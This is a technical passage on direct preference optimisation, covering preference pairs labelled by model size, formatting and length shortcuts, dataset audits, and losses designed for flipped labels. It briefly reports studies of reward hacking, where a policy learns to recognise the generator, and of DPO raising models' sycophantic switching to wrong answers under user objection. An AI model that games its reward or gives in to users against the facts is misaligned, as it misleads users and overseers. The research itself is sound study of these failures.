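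The Olmo 3 developers then used the method in a full training pipeline. Further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made their reasoning model worse, but DPO with those traces as the preferred responses and traces from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones raised its average score from 70.1 to 72.7. Their ordinary chat model, according to *Olmo 3*, averaged 51.9 before training on preference pairs. Size-labelled pairs raised its average to 57.6, the best GPT-judged pairs to 57.4, and a combination of both to 60.4.

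In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the result to mathematical reasoning. Unverified pairs from two small models helped an 8B model about as much as verified pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

Even the proponents found exceptions. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, pairing a 72B model with a 32B or 14B one lowered the student's score. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that a same-family pair, 7B over 3B, lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points on a question-answering benchmark.

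### What else a fixed pair teaches

One experiment offered in support of the hypothesis also shows its danger. Geng and colleagues took a 3B Llama model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response and trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. After training, the model wrote 81.1 headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses instead lowered the number from 5.9 to 4.4. DPO therefore extrapolates from small differences in formatting as well as in quality.

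Curci and colleagues argue that this happens whenever one pair of models writes a whole dataset. They kept the prompts from the preference data designed for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which many models had written the responses and a judge had labelled them. They regenerated every response with a single pair of models and labelled each pair by model size. Each training run lasted 1,000 steps of 128 pairs.

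In the first round, Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The team trained six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training on the original data improved each model's average score across seven benchmarks. Training on the single-pair data made three models worse and helped the other three less than the original data did.

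The gap was widest on OLMo2-1B-SFT itself. The original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while single-pair data lowered it by a mean of 0.14 points across five pairs. The best of the five pairs raised it by 0.67 points.

Length explains only part of this. The chosen response was longer in more than 80% of the Qwen and Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. It was longer less than half the time in the two OLMo2 pairs, but these pairs also lowered the score of OLMo2-1B-SFT. All the runs used a length-normalised DPO loss, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, and the failure still occurred.

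During training, reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, was about 27% higher on single-pair data, although the resulting models were worse. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy took a shortcut by learning to recognise the generator. This is plausible, but the higher accuracy could have another cause. Regenerating the responses changed the number of generators, the quality gap and the source of the labels, and a wider or more consistent quality gap would also make the labels easier to fit.

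A more direct test used responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A logistic regression scored each response on 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, but not on content or length. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one, was 83% for one of the OLMo2 pairs and 100% for another pair picked as an extreme case. The shortcut was therefore available in maths, but the test does not show that DPO used it, and the paper reports no corresponding AUROC for the judged data.

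### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides accept that DPO learns from the difference between the responses, but they disagree about how much of that difference reflects quality. The theorem does not settle this, because it assumes the teachers' errors are drawn at random. Two models from one developer are not random draws, and their shared habits may align with the student's own mistakes.

The experiments conflict even when the same models generated the pairs. Training on the Olmo 3 chat data, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, produced a gain of 5.7 points. Curci and colleagues tested that pairing on five models and found changes between −0.14 and +0.67. The students, prompts, benchmarks and amount of training all differed. The Olmo 3 developers tuned the size of the dataset because some scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while Curci and colleagues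 always used 128,000 pairs and tuned the learning rate. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so success with one student is weak evidence that the same pairing will help another.

Benchmark gains also don't reliably show what a model has learned. Lee and colleagues trained on maths pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers, all written by one model. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, including when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning steps matters more than the final answer. The gains are so small that some may be unrelated to what the labels favoured.

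### When more generators help

If many models write the responses, the formula uses the average gap between the rates, so pairs in which the model whose response was chosen uses more lists can offset pairs in which it uses fewer. Curci and colleagues show that the classifier's accuracy falls to one half if labels depend only on quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool of models. A larger pool will not remove the length bias if stronger models generally write longer answers.

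The generators must also vary within each domain. If one pair of generators writes all the maths and another writes all the code, the dataset has four generators, but each domain still has the bias of a single pair.

To test the idea without a judge, the team sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. Each pair contained responses from models in two different tiers, with the higher tier's response as the chosen one. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in points.

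| Trained model | Original data, with judge | Single pairs, average of five | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models improved on the single-pair average, but all four stayed well below the results from the judged data. The design may explain part of the remaining gap. Top-tier models wrote only chosen responses and bottom-tier models only rejected ones, so any trait that distinguishes the tiers still predicts the label. A judge can choose a weak model's response on prompts that the model answers well.

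### A bias that no single pair contains

Counting features works only for features that appear in the responses. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a bias that does not seem to appear there. They asked models 1,000 factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. The 11 objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook disagreed. The 7B Olmo 3 chat model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it.

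The training pairs contain almost nothing that resembles this behaviour. Only 4% have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, none of which show the model giving in. A judge model labelled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's stance. By the formula above, a classifier using only agreement with the user would be right about 50.2% of the time, so this feature would pass the test.

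The generators nevertheless differed greatly. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the size-labelled half of the data, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. Quality does not appear in this expression. The student learns whatever makes text more typical of $C$ than of $R$, and that can carry over to situations outside the data.

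To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on data from different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate with an $R^2$ of 0.76. Training on only the size-labelled pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the log-ratio may partly stand in for some other effect of size, but the reversal still shows that the direction of the labels drives the change.

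Six alternatives to DPO, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase. Deleting 60,000 pairs with a filtering method also had little effect, although the same method had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000. The signal behind the sycophancy seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

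Training on pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from a pool of 23 models raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full data, which again favours mixed generators. The evidence covers only student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual quiz.

### What audits of public datasets find

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) examined five public DPO datasets by scoring both responses in every pair with a separate reward model. The chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because faults in code are easier to see.

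The remaining 20–30% is not an estimate of the labelling error, because some of these pairs are close calls and in others the reward model is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right either, since a reward model that has learned to favour length will agree with labels that favour length.

This kind of audit can still improve the data. Djuhera and colleagues used their scores, along with ratings of prompt quality and task type, to select a mixture from all five datasets. The mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and beat it on key benchmarks. They found that filtering on a single score was not enough.

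Their breakdown by task also shows that requests for information make up 37–51% of the four general datasets, so rates calculated over a whole dataset mostly reflect those prompts and may not hold for maths or code.

### Checks in order

The cheapest checks come first, and only the last requires any DPO training.

1. Tabulate which model wrote each response against its label, separately for each domain. If a model appears only on the chosen side or only on the rejected side, its habits can predict the label.
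2. Count length, lists, headings and other visible features in chosen and rejected responses, and apply the formula within each domain. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 1.6 points, so a result of 55% is unlikely to be chance.
3. Train a classifier on all the style features together, keeping both responses to a prompt in the same fold. Run it on a dataset with mixed generators as well, to have something to compare the score with.
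4. Where a feature predicts the label, have someone judge a sample of pairs again with that feature held fixed. If the preferences disappear, the feature was probably driving the labels.
5. Test the generators themselves for behaviour that the pairs rarely show, such as giving in to a user's objection. A large difference between the chosen and rejected models is a warning even if every pair looks neutral.
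6. Run a pilot with the labels as they are and another with the labels reversed, and measure the unwanted behaviour in both models. The pilot should not be too small: in the experiments by Blank and colleagues, sycophancy reached its full level only with at least 75,000 pairs.

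## Losses built for randomly flipped labels

If an audit finds wrong labels with no visible pattern, a developer can keep the pairs and change the loss. Conservative DPO, robust DPO, IPO, ROPO and SymPO each replace the DPO loss, $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, with another function of the same margin $m$.

Reversing a label swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which changes the sign of the margin. A flipped pair therefore contributes $\ell(-m)$ where the correct label would have contributed $\ell(m)$. The two differ by exactly the margin:

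$$\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m.$$

### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, a 2023 proposal by Mitchell, applies label smoothing to DPO. The developer picks a rate $\varepsilon$ at which labels might be wrong, and the loss averages over both possible labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

This loss differs from DPO only by a small penalty on the margin $m$. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the penalty lowers the weight of every pair from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. The weight reaches zero at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Above that margin, updates shrink it.

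The argument for conservative DPO's robustness is that it limits overfitting. Most preference pairs appear in a dataset once, with one label. DPO can always lower the loss on such a pair by widening its margin, so a large network may fit a wrong label with growing confidence. Conservative DPO removes the incentive to widen the margin beyond 2.2.

But limiting the margin does not undo the effect of the flips. In the earlier example, flipping 10% of the labels lowers a response's win rate from 88% to 80.4%. With unlimited data, plain DPO fits the 80.4%, while conservative DPO smooths the already noisy labels and fits 74.3%, which is further from the true 88%.

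### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO to remove the effect of the flips on average. Their loss subtracts the reversed-label term where conservative DPO adds it, and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The proof that this works takes two lines. Let $m$ be the margin under the correct label. The observed label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average loss is

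$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m).$$

The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The loss on noisy labels, averaged over the flips, therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The proof requires a flip rate that is known, below one half, and the same for every pair.

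Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the correction increases the bound on the estimation error by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes bounded model scores and a starting model that covers the relevant features well.

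The weight of a pair becomes $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is higher than under DPO whether the label is correct or wrong. Mislabelled pairs therefore produce larger updates in the wrong direction, and the method relies on the correctly labelled majority to outweigh them.

The weight also never falls to zero. Widening the margin on a single pair always reduces its loss, which has no lower limit. The theory avoids this problem by bounding the parameters, but a network that can memorise individual pairs has no such bound. Robust DPO removes the bias that flips cause on average, but it may worsen the overfitting that conservative DPO was meant to control.

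### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the flip rate. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the assumed rate, $\varepsilon$ the true one and $p$ the clean preference. With unlimited data, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives a fitted preference of

$$\sigma(m) = \frac12 + \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}\Big(p - \frac12\Big).$$

Any assumed flip rate below one half preserves the sign of $p - \frac12$, so a wrong guess changes how strongly the model prefers one response, but not which response it prefers. The table uses $p = 0.88$ and a true flip rate of 10%.

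| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.804 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.838 | 1.64 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 0.880 | 1.99 |
| 0.15 | 0.934 | 2.65 |
| 0.20 | above 1 | no finite optimum |

Setting the estimated flip rate $\hat\varepsilon$ too low leaves part of the shrinkage in place, which does little harm. Setting it too high is riskier, because if the observed win rate exceeds $1-\hat\varepsilon$, no probability satisfies the equation and the margin grows as long as training continues. This happens first on the clearest pairs, where nearly every annotator agrees.

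The flip rate is easy to overestimate. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, measured how often human annotators, two language models and the dataset's own labels agreed on pairs of forum-post summaries. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which they interpreted as a noise level of roughly 25–45%. Much of that disagreement could come from close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. Setting the flip rate in robust DPO to 0.3 on that basis would leave the loss without a minimum on any kind of pair that annotators label the same way more than 70% of the time.

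In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune the rate by cross-validation. On a public dialogue dataset with an unknown noise level, they tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results at 0.1.

### IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), by Azar and colleagues, drops the logistic loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the formula, which in terms of the margin is

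$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

Here $m/\beta$ is the change in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, and $\tau$ sets a target for that change. With $\tau = \beta$, the target margin is one half. At $\beta = 0.1$, reaching it requires raising the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150.

When every annotator prefers the same response, DPO's optimum is an infinite margin between the two responses, however strongly DPO is set to penalize moving away from the reference policy. One argument for IPO is that it avoids this by giving the margin a finite target. IPO also does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

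Neither property makes it immune to flips. Averaging the loss over both labels with $\tau = \beta$ gives an optimal margin of $(1-2\varepsilon)(p-\frac12)$, so flips shrink every pair's margin by the same factor. A squared loss also penalises large errors heavily. If the model has reached the target margin on a pair and a wrong label then contradicts it, the pair has twice the weight it had at the start of training, and that weight keeps growing with the size of the disagreement. Under DPO, a pair's weight can at most double from its starting value.

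Another drawback of IPO's finite target is that a model with zero loss can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. This happens when the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds its log-probability for the chosen response by more than the target.

### ROPO

Conservative DPO, robust DPO and IPO all give a pair more weight the more the model disagrees with its label. Liang and colleagues reversed this for large disagreements. They reasoned that if a partly trained model strongly prefers the rejected response, the label is probably wrong. Their loss, robust preference optimisation (ROPO), multiplies DPO's weight by $\sigma(m)$:

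$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \sigma(-m), \qquad \text{weight} = \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m).$$

The weight is largest when the margin is zero and falls equally on either side. The table shows how a pair's weight changes from its value at the start of training, when every margin is zero. The assumed flip rate is 0.1, and IPO uses $\tau = \beta$.

| Loss | Margin of 2 | Margin of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24 | 1.76 |
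| Conservative DPO | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Robust DPO | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| IPO | −3 | 5 |
| ROPO | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The sigmoid loss also has a useful algebraic property. Since $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$, averaging over random flips gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m).$$

Random label flips scale the loss down and add a constant, neither of which moves the minimum. The developer does not need to know the flip rate, only that it is below one half and the same for every pair. Liang and colleagues prove this and show that it does not hold for DPO and IPO.

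The version they recommend is a weighted sum of the sigmoid loss and the DPO loss, because the sigmoid loss alone may learn too cautiously from clean data. The sum no longer has the property, so the theorem does not cover it. (NaPO, the objective that Zhang and colleagues built for image-and-text pairs, also blends a loss of this type with DPO.)

They also checked whether the model's margins help identify wrong labels, as the weighting assumes. After one epoch on dialogue data with 20% of the labels flipped, the margins contradicted the flipped labels more than the clean ones. With 40% flipped, the margins separated the two groups less clearly.

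### SymPO

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises the argument. A loss is symmetric if $L(m) + L(-m)$ is constant, and symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO) means training on the margin with any such loss. Examples include the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1 and is flat elsewhere.

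Their guarantee concerns rankings. A reward is rank-preserving if it orders every two responses as the true reward does, and they prove that a policy whose implicit reward is rank-preserving earns a higher true reward on average than the reference policy. A symmetric loss on noisy labels leads to such a policy under three conditions:

- the better response wins more than half the time on clean labels;
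- every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data;
- the reference policy gives every response some probability, and the responses are not all equally good.

The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. It applies to plain DPO as well, though the paper does not mention this. Random flips at a rate below one half never change which response wins the majority of comparisons, and the paper's theorem covers any loss whose minimum agrees with the majority, including the logistic loss. With a symmetric loss, flips also preserve the ranking of all candidate models by average loss, not just which one is ideal. This matters when the model is too limited to reach the ideal.

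Symmetric losses also discard information about how strongly a response is preferred. For a response that wins 51% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.04. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin widens for any response that wins a majority, and the ramp loss reaches its minimum at any margin of 1 or more. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses cannot recover the size of the reward.

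The paper also claims to handle asymmetric noise, where annotators who see two responses side by side wrongly reject the first at one rate and the second at another. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both the margin and the label, so the loss stays the same. The paper concludes that the asymmetric errors are equivalent to random flips at the average of the two rates.

This holds if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. It fails in the paper's motivating example, where an annotator favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Suppose the first response always comes from GPT-4, and on some close pairs the older model's response would win 60% of clean comparisons. If annotators flip 40% of those wins to GPT-4 and never flip the other way, GPT-4's response wins $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 64\%$ of the labels. Both error rates are below one half and their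 average is only 24%, but most labels now favour the worse response. Nishimori and colleagues list such content-dependent flips as a limitation of their analysis.

### Results with injected flips

Researchers usually test these losses by randomly flipping a known share of the labels in a public dataset and training on the result. The 2024 experiments reported large effects using models that are now old.

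Chowdhury and colleagues trained gpt2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 pairs that clearly differed in sentiment, reversed 40% of the labels, and scored the output with a sentiment classifier. Trained on the flipped labels, robust DPO reached a mean score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the same flipped labels, standard DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. By the formula relating flip rate to the data needed, 10,000 pairs at this flip rate are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, so the task was probably easy to learn. The score measures only sentiment, which favours a loss that keeps widening the margins.

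On the dialogue data, which had no added label flips, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO's combined loss on GPT-J-6B, using summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). The language model Qwen-Max judged the outputs, and the numbers are win rates against the starting model.

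| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.2 | 58.9 | 46.7 |
| Conservative DPO | 69.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| IPO | 59.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 |
| ROPO | 82.3 | 79.4 | 71.2 |

In a human check on 100 prompts, ROPO also beat DPO, by 80% to 20% at the highest flip rate. But the effect depended heavily on the dataset. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH), with Pythia-2.8B, DPO scored 58.3 without added flips and 59.2 with 40%, while ROPO stayed within two points of 61. Liang and colleagues suggest that the starting model had already learned from the same preferences, so further training could do little to improve or worsen it.

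The more recent comparison, by Nishimori and colleagues, found much smaller differences. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH or from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. Robust DPO received the true flip rate. For ROPO they used only its loss and left out the data filtering and resampling that a later version of the method includes. GPT-4o-mini compared the outputs with reference responses, which gave these win rates:

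| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even with a perfect estimate of the noise. The sigmoid loss did best on both datasets when 40% of the labels were flipped. On UltraFeedback it led DPO by 5.2 points, but it led by 3.0 points without any added flips, so more than half of its advantage may not come from resistance to the added flips. The original labels also contain some noise, and resistance to that noise could explain part of the 3.0-point lead. The ten random seeds varied the generated responses, not the training runs, so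 the significance tests do not cover differences between training runs.

A toy experiment in the same paper shows a much larger benefit. A network learned from 10,000 labelled pairs which of two handwritten digits is larger. Flipping 40% of the labels cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss, and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. The network trained for 100 epochs, long enough to memorise wrong labels, whereas the language model saw each pair once. Symmetric losses probably help most when a model can memorise its training labels, so a developer who trains for a single epoch can expect a smaller benefit.

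In the published version of *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SymPO as competitive with or better than existing robust methods when noise is high.

### Random flips shrink the solution, but a spurious feature turns it

None of these experiments tests whether the losses remove a length bias. The derivation below applies the equilibrium equation for log-linear policies, $\Sigma\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu$, to the losses to predict whether they would. It does not come from any of the papers.

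A flipped label reverses the feature difference $\Delta\phi$ of a pair. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the average difference becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\mu$. The matrix $\Sigma$ stays the same, because it contains products of two differences and both change sign. DPO on flipped labels therefore settles at

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,(1-2\varepsilon)\,\mu,$$

which is the clean solution multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$.

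Near a margin of zero, each loss can be approximated as $L(m) \approx L(0) - w\,m + \frac{c}{2}m^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{w}{c\beta}\mu$ on clean labels, so the choice of loss changes only the factor in front of $\mu$. DPO has $w = \frac12$ and $c = \frac14$. Conservative DPO lowers $w$ to $\frac12(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$ and robust DPO raises it to $\frac{1}{2(1-2\hat\varepsilon)}$, while both keep $c = \frac14$. For IPO, the factor $\frac{w}{c\beta}$ is $\frac{1}{2\tau}$.

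Without flipped labels, the weights in the two-feature example are 0.458 for accuracy and 0.208 for length, in units of $2/\beta$. The table shows the weights when 20% of labels are flipped, the assumed flip rate is correct, and $\tau = \beta = 0.1$. The last column gives the factor by which training raises the odds of the longer of two equally accurate responses.

| Loss and labels | Accuracy | Length | Odds factor |
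|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.458 | 0.208 | 65 |
| DPO, 20% flips | 0.275 | 0.125 | 12 |
| Conservative DPO, 20% flips | 0.165 | 0.075 | 4.5 |
| Robust DPO, 20% flips | 0.458 | 0.208 | 65 |
| IPO, 20% flips | 0.069 | 0.031 | 1.9 |

The weight on length is 45% of the weight on accuracy in every row. An unbiased solution would put no weight on length, but the surplus length of the chosen responses makes it positive. The flips and the three losses only scale both weights by the same factor. Since the ranking of responses by implicit reward depends only on the ratio of the weights, all five models would have the same accuracy on a reversed test set.

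Models trained with robust DPO and conservative DPO would still write different text. As intended, robust DPO restores the solution that plain DPO would reach without randomly flipped labels, but that solution includes the length bias. Conservative DPO reduces the preference for long answers, but it reduces the preference for accurate ones just as much. Raising $\beta$ in plain DPO gives the same reduction.

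This scaling may explain why robust DPO produced longer answers and higher win rates than DPO in the length-bias experiment by Afzali and colleagues, while conservative DPO produced shorter answers and lower win rates. Robust DPO would amplify everything the model learns from the data, and conservative DPO would dampen it. IPO fits this pattern less neatly because its answers were shorter than DPO's at 30% bias (372 tokens against 407) but slightly longer at 50% (426 against 418).

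The same team also reversed labels on pairs in which one response was much more harmful than the other, and scored the trained models for harmfulness, where lower is better. At 15% noise, robust DPO scored 3.96, DPO 3.67, IPO 3.57 and conservative DPO 3.28. At 5%, however, conservative DPO scored worst of the four. No loss reliably removed the bias, although IPO scored a little better than DPO at each noise level tested.

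*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) found a similar limit for IPO. On biased preference data, both DPO and IPO did significantly worse than a method that first trains a separate reward model and then fits the policy to its scores. On unbiased data, all three methods performed about equally well.

The derivation requires small margins for DPO and conservative DPO, and the clean example is already near the edge of that range. For IPO, it is exact at any margin because the loss is quadratic. Robust DPO with the correct flip rate has the same average loss as clean DPO, so it has exactly the same solution, including the bias. These results assume a log-linear policy with fixed features and enough data to ignore sampling error. A neural network that memorises some wrong labels and not others could behave differently.

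The equation gives no equilibrium for the sigmoid loss, which has $c = 0$, so symmetric losses need a separate argument. Random flips multiply the sigmoid loss's average gradient by $1-2\varepsilon$ at every point in training. This slows training but doesn't change its path, so the model learns to put the same weight on length as it would with clean labels.

A model trained with the sigmoid loss could rely on length more than one trained with DPO. Suppose the longer response is better in 90% of pairs, and a model that has learned only length gives those pairs a margin of 2 and the exceptions, where the shorter response is better, a margin of −2. DPO gives each exception 7.4 times the weight of each other pair, which nearly makes up for their small number, and the length margin settles at 2.2. The sigmoid loss weights every pair equally in this example, so the majority outweighs the exceptions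 nine to one and the length margin keeps growing. A correctly labelled exception has the same negative margin as a mislabelled pair, so a loss that depends only on the margin cannot discount one without discounting the other.

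## Giving less weight to suspect pairs

A method can estimate how reliable each label is and weight the pair accordingly, rather than assume one error rate for the whole dataset. Some methods base this estimate on the mismatch between the label and the model's own prediction, while others use the annotator's record, the content of the pair, or a bias the developer already knows about.

### Dr. DPO: favouring pairs that the model already fits

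Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO), by Wu and colleagues, replaces DPO's average over the dataset with an average over a reweighted version of it. A KL divergence limits how far the reweighted data can depart from the original. The resulting loss has a closed form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta'}\log\sigma(m)\Big)\Big] = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

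The new parameter $\beta'$ controls how unequal the weights can be. In the gradient, each pair keeps its DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ but also gets a factor

$$w = \frac{\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}]},$$

which is small when the model disagrees with the label. A very large $\beta'$ makes every factor close to 1 and brings back ordinary DPO. The method takes one extra line of code, and the recommended default is $\beta' = 1$.

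Wu and colleagues illustrate the reweighting with two pairs whose values of $\log\sigma(m)$ are −0.1 and −1.0. The second value is lower because that pair's label is flipped. At $\beta' = 0.1$ the factors are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair contributes almost nothing. The default, $\beta' = 1$, is much milder, with factors of 1.42 and 0.58. The flipped pair still has 2.7 times the total weight of the clean one, down from 6.6 times under DPO.

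The paper describes this as optimising against the worst case, but the formula does the opposite. It picks the reweighting under which the current model looks best. A true worst case would emphasise the pairs that the model gets wrong, including the mislabelled ones. (DPO-PRO, a related method, does take a worst case, but over how strongly each pair is preferred, so it is most cautious about weak preferences.)

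At the default setting, Dr. DPO's loss becomes $-\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)]$, which is lowest exactly where the average of ROPO's sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-m)$, is lowest. Over a full dataset, the two methods therefore have the same optimum and tolerate random flips equally well, but training in small batches makes the match approximate.

### RE-PO: estimating who is reliable

RE-PO (robust enhanced policy optimisation) treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate it by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden variables and refitting the model. They assume that annotator $k$ gives the correct label with probability $\eta_k$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular label is correct is

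$$w = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(m)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-m)} = \sigma\Big(m + \log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}\Big).$$

The rearranged form on the right adds the model's margin to a term for the annotator's record. An annotator who is right 90% of the time contributes 2.2, so their label has an even chance of being correct when the margin is −2.2.

The policy then trains on $w\,\ell(m) + (1-w)\,\ell(-m)$, where $\ell$ is the DPO loss. This is conservative DPO with a separate error rate, $1-w$, for each pair. The annotator's new reliability is the average of $w$ over all the labels they gave. In practice, each training step computes $w$ for a small batch, takes one gradient step, and moves each annotator's reliability $\eta_k$ part of the way towards the average of $w$ over their labels in that batch.

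Cao and colleagues say that when $w$ is close to zero, the loss reverses direction and trains towards the true preference. With one gradient step per estimate, however, the method discounts a label from an annotator it considers reliable but never trains against it, because the weight of a pair, $w - \sigma(m)$, is positive whenever $\eta_k$ exceeds one half.

Under their theorem, the estimates converge to the annotators' true reliabilities if the model's preference probabilities are already perfectly calibrated and data is unlimited. At the start of training, every $\sigma(m)$ is one half, so $w$ equals $\eta_k$ and the estimates do not change. They become informative only once the model has learned preferences from the same labels.

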